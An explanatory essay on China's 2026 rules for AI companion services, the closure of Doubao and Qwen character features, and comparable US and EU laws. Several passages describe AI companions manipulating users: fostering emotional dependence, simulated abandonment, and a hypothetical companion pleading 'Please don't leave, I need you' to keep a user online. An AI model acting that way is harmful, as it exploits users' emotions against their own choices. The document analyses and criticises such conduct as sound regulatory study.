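China's Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication and offer the Chinese public "sustained emotional interaction". Customer service, work assistants, education and research tools are exempt unless they involve such interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the Measures are unlikely to apply to companies operating from abroad.

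The Measures are more complicated than a ban on emotional dependence, which is how commentators tend to describe them. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), by シティユーワ法律事務所, gives the full text in Japanese translation.

| Article | What it forbids or requires | Is harm part of the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| 8(5) | No pandering to users so much that they become emotionally dependent or addicted | Yes, damage to their real relationships |
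| 8(6) | No psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions | Yes, damage to their lawful rights and interests |
| 10 | No service may have the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing addiction | No |
| 18 | Users must learn that they are talking to an AI, and get a reminder of the time after every two hours of continuous use | No |
| 19 | Users must have an easy way to leave, and the provider may not obstruct them by continuing the interaction | No |

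The two best-known bans, in Article 8, are therefore closer to the EU's than is usually assumed. In translation, the wording more naturally requires both dependence and damaged relationships for a breach, though Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* treats either as enough. Articles 10 and 19 differ more from the EU's approach, because a provider can break them even if every user is happy and healthy.

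The two-hour reminder goes to all users. Users who show signs of excessive dependence must also get a prominent notice, such as a pop-up, that an AI wrote what they are reading. There is little evidence that this notice or other reminders make users less attached to the AI.

Minors get much stricter protection. Providers may not offer anyone under 18 a virtual partner or relative, and need a parent's consent before offering other human-like services to a child under 14. They must also build a minor mode with time limits, and let guardians receive safety alerts, block characters and cap spending. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors, in which over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI.

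Providers must file a safety assessment with provincial regulators when they launch a service or add a relevant feature, and when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers training data, crisis response, users' ages and how long they use the service, among other things. Just Security points out that emotional dependence isn't a category of its own. A company could therefore describe its safeguards in detail without measuring whether users are able to stop using the service.

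Some duties intrude on adults' privacy. If a user clearly threatens suicide, the provider must intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. The December 2025 draft also required a human to take over the conversation, but the final text does not. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) reports the objection that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private might make things worse.

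What counts as "emotional interaction" remains unclear. Singer and Sheehan describe a test proposed by the legal scholar Hong Yanqing, under which a dialogue qualifies if it meets two of three criteria: the system actively recognises emotions, the results affect its replies, and it writes in a structured empathetic style. The sleepless user's assistant, though a general one, would probably qualify once it detected distress and answered "That sounds exhausting". 董 and 汪 (2026) also criticise the Measures' definitions in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, and would consider a user's mental state when deciding who needs special protection.

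The fines are small. The maximum is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), and it applies only when someone's life or health has been harmed. That amount would buy 400 months of the most expensive subscription to Doubao, ByteDance's AI assistant. Regulators can also order a company to stop providing the service, which is a much greater threat.

### The end of Doubao's and Qwen's personas

Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen let users build characters with their own names, personalities and ways of speaking. In early July both services announced plans to close the feature. The Next Web (2026) reports that Qwen disabled its human-like and user-made characters on 10 July and its wider agent functions by 15 July. Doubao closed its feature on 15 July, with old conversations available until 15 October. Tencent had already removed a similar feature from its Yuanbao assistant in June.

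Nobody outside the companies knows how many relationships this ended. According to The Next Web, Doubao had 382 million monthly users in May, but ByteDance's last count of characters dates from 2024, when the app had more than 8 million characters and 26 million users.

The Measures did not require these closures for adults. The Star's *Beijing edict leaves Chinese with virtual lovers heartbroken* (2026) attributes them partly to the burden of overseeing use and compliance. Peking University law professor Xue Jun told 宋 and 温 (2026), in *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长”*, that companies preferred to close the features rather than risk breaking a rule whose central term they couldn't clearly define. An industry source quoted by 李 (2026), in *AI情感陪伴新规施行在即，豆包、千问、元宝下架智能体服务*, adds that the companies had not finished the new safety assessments. Money was also a factor. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security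 company 360, described companions as a drain on resources with high risk and low returns.

Many users were devastated. Yan Yongqi, a 19-year-old student who had exchanged 280,000 messages with a virtual boyfriend, told The Star that it was like hearing the date of a lover's death. Fu (2026) reports in *‘I still miss him’* that people deleted the apps in protest, urged one another to call the authorities and tried to revive their companions elsewhere by uploading old chats. Some suspected that the government's motive was to get women to have more children, though Fu's report gives no evidence of this. Just Security found that some parents were relieved.

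The interviews in Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* show that the closures affected very different uses. A user called Tang had been developing plots for original characters, which is closer to writing a novel than to having a boyfriend. Another, surnamed Chen, had built a copy of an ex-boyfriend from recordings of his voice. She became addicted to chatting with it, which made her cling to the past, but she would gladly pay to have the chatbot back.

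### Whether the shutdown overrode users' choices

Companies often close products, and no user has a right to a free service forever. Defenders of the shutdown can add that adults still had an alternative, because ByteDance sent Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its role-playing app, where they could rebuild their characters. A regulator might also say that users' grief proves how dependent they had become.

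Maoxiang was a worse alternative than it sounds, since Tang found that it showed ads and that its characters easily dropped out of their roles. For someone attached to a particular character, a new one with the same description may not be a substitute. Grief over losing a character doesn't by itself show that the attachment was harmful.

The shutdown therefore overrode a choice that the law had left to many adults. The companies removed an option openly and without impairing anyone's judgement, so this wasn't manipulation. ByteDance and Alibaba made the decision, but regulators made it more likely by putting a vague rule into force before explaining how to comply. 吕 (2026), in *豆包、千问同步下线智能体功能，网友不满平台动作“一刀切”*, notes that detailed standards were still missing less than two weeks before the deadline. Users quoted there suggested checking identities to keep children out, or charging for the feature.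 Either would have protected minors while restricting adults much less.

Chen's case is the hardest because she thinks the relationship harmed her but wants it back, and she would probably be better off without it. A friend might be glad it ended. But the companies closed her account for reasons unrelated to her circumstances, and the measure that happened to help her also took away Tang's stories.

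Even if the closure was necessary, it could have been gentler on users. Article 20 of the Measures requires advance notice when a service ends but sets no minimum period, and Article 16 lets users copy their chat histories. Qwen's users could save their conversations before the closure, but they lost access on the day the Measures took effect, too late for the new right to help them. Chen Yu, a researcher at Fudan University, told Sixth Tone that platforms should give people ways to save memories, move their characters and mourn. Requiring a fixed notice period and a usable export format would make most of these suggestions law.

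### The United States: suicide, children and disclosure

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is an AI whenever a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must also have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user every three hours to take a break and must protect the user from sexually explicit material. People injured by a violation can sue the operator.

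New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, also requires operators to detect signs of suicidal thinking and refer users to crisis services. At the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that, operators must tell users of any age that the companion isn't human. The state's attorney general enforces the law.

Two further laws, Oregon's SB 1546 and Washington's HB 2225, take effect on 1 January 2027. They come closest to addressing manipulation itself, because they ban specific tactics, including reward loops and messages that simulate abandonment. But Just Security reports that these bans protect only minors. No American statute has a general rule against making adults dependent.

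In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit the risks to children. Nearly a year later, according to Just Security, the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action. The FTC can already act against unfair practices, but it has to show substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. Under its long-standing policy, emotional distress alone usually doesn't count as substantial injury.

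*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) describes the American approach as leaving intimacy with AI to each user's choice, with the law intervening only in extreme cases such as suicide. It describes the Chinese approach as assuming that users are vulnerable and treating their relationships with other people as something the state should protect. This contrast fits the laws on adults well but those on children less well, since Oregon and Washington also treat young users as easy to exploit.

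### One plea under three systems

Suppose the sleepless user, an adult who knows their companion is an AI, types "Goodbye, I'm logging off." The companion replies, "Please don't leave, I need you," and the user stays for another half hour. No court is known to have decided such a case, so the verdicts in the table are inferences from the rules.

| Rule | What someone would have to show | Likely verdict |
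|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | A manipulative technique, a changed decision and likely significant harm | Lawful for one evening, possibly unlawful if repeated for months |
| EU unfair practices directive | Pressure that significantly impairs an average consumer's freedom of choice | Arguable |
| China, Article 19 | A request to leave and a reply that obstructs it | Unlawful |
| California and New York | A missing disclosure or suicide protocol | Lawful |
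| Oregon and Washington, from 2027 | Simulated abandonment aimed at a minor | Lawful, because the user is an adult |
| US federal law on unfair practices | Substantial injury the user couldn't reasonably avoid | Probably lawful |

China's rule is the easiest to apply because the transcript contains nearly all the evidence. But if the user had typed "I should try to sleep", the provider could argue that this was a remark and not a request to leave. Article 19 mentions keywords and voice commands, and a company might recognise only a few set phrases. Regulators should probably expect a language model that can discuss a user's childhood to recognise a hint that the user wants to leave.

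The legal analysis of the companion's plea would change if the user were fifteen. Oregon and Washington could treat it as simulated abandonment, and the EU could apply its ban on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, though it would still have to show likely harm. In China, the provider could not lawfully have offered the user a virtual partner.

### Significant harm or a forbidden method

The best argument for a harm threshold is that manipulation is hard to define. If regulators could punish any influence that bypassed someone's reasoning, they might penalize sad songs and charity appeals. A threshold limits regulators to serious cases and lets adults tolerate some emotional pressure from products they like. It also gives companies some protection against complaints about a single clumsy sentence.

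But a threshold of significant harm works badly when the harm is small, slow and spread over many people. In the farewell study by De Freitas and colleagues, needy replies kept people talking for 26 seconds longer than a neutral goodbye. If a million users reacted the same way, they would lose about 7,200 hours in total, and none would have suffered significant harm. The AI Act's preamble recognises that harms can accumulate over time, but someone still has to prove that the companion caused them, and the company owns the records that could help settle this.

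Lawsuits have the same weakness. Singer and Sheehan suggest that liability may work best for continuing harms to individuals, and detailed rules for larger threats. Liability seems to suit a bereaved family with a transcript, but a user is unlikely to sue over 26 seconds.

Banning a method avoids the problem of proof only if officials can recognise the method. A rule against obstructing a user who asks to leave meets that standard, but a rule against controlling users' psychology is too vague, because almost any persuasive product might break it. The Chinese companies responded to vague rules by deleting harmless characters along with harmful ones. A sensible law would therefore ban a short list of recognisable tactics without requiring harm, and add a broad ban with a harm threshold for tactics not on the list. The EU's unfair practices directive already does something similar for shops,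 with a blacklist as well as general tests.

### Free speech and paternalism

In the United States, even a short list of banned practices would face a free-speech challenge. The Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors in 2011, and a company could argue that a chatbot character who clings to users is fiction too. Courts haven't decided whether a chatbot's words are protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that they were, and the parties later settled.

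A law that makes AI companions stop when the user says goodbye has a better chance of surviving a free-speech challenge than one that forbids them to sound hurt. A ban on sounding hurt would restrict words because of the emotion they express, while a rule about stopping only enforces the listener's decision. In 1970 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders make companies stop sending them certain advertisements, reasoning that nobody has a right to press material on an unwilling recipient. A user who has just said goodbye is in much the same position as those householders.

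The danger to free speech is more obvious in China, where the rules give the state some control over what AI companions may discuss. The same article that forbids emotional manipulation also forbids companions to generate content that violates "core socialist values". App stores must check a service's safety assessment before listing it.

The charge of paternalism applies to some measures more than others. A reminder after two hours is a minor annoyance, and an exit rule gives users what they say they want. Contacting a relative against an adult's wishes is much more intrusive, and only a serious danger can justify it. In an interview in *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026), the researcher Xin Yanyan, who broadly supports the Measures, concedes that regulators will have to keep working out how to balance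 users' autonomy against their protection.

An exit rule can be paternalistic in the unusual case where an adult wants a companion that sulks when they leave, as part of a story they enjoy. Article 19 has no exception for this. A law could let adults turn this behavior on in advance, provided that the character still lets them go when they say goodnight a second time.
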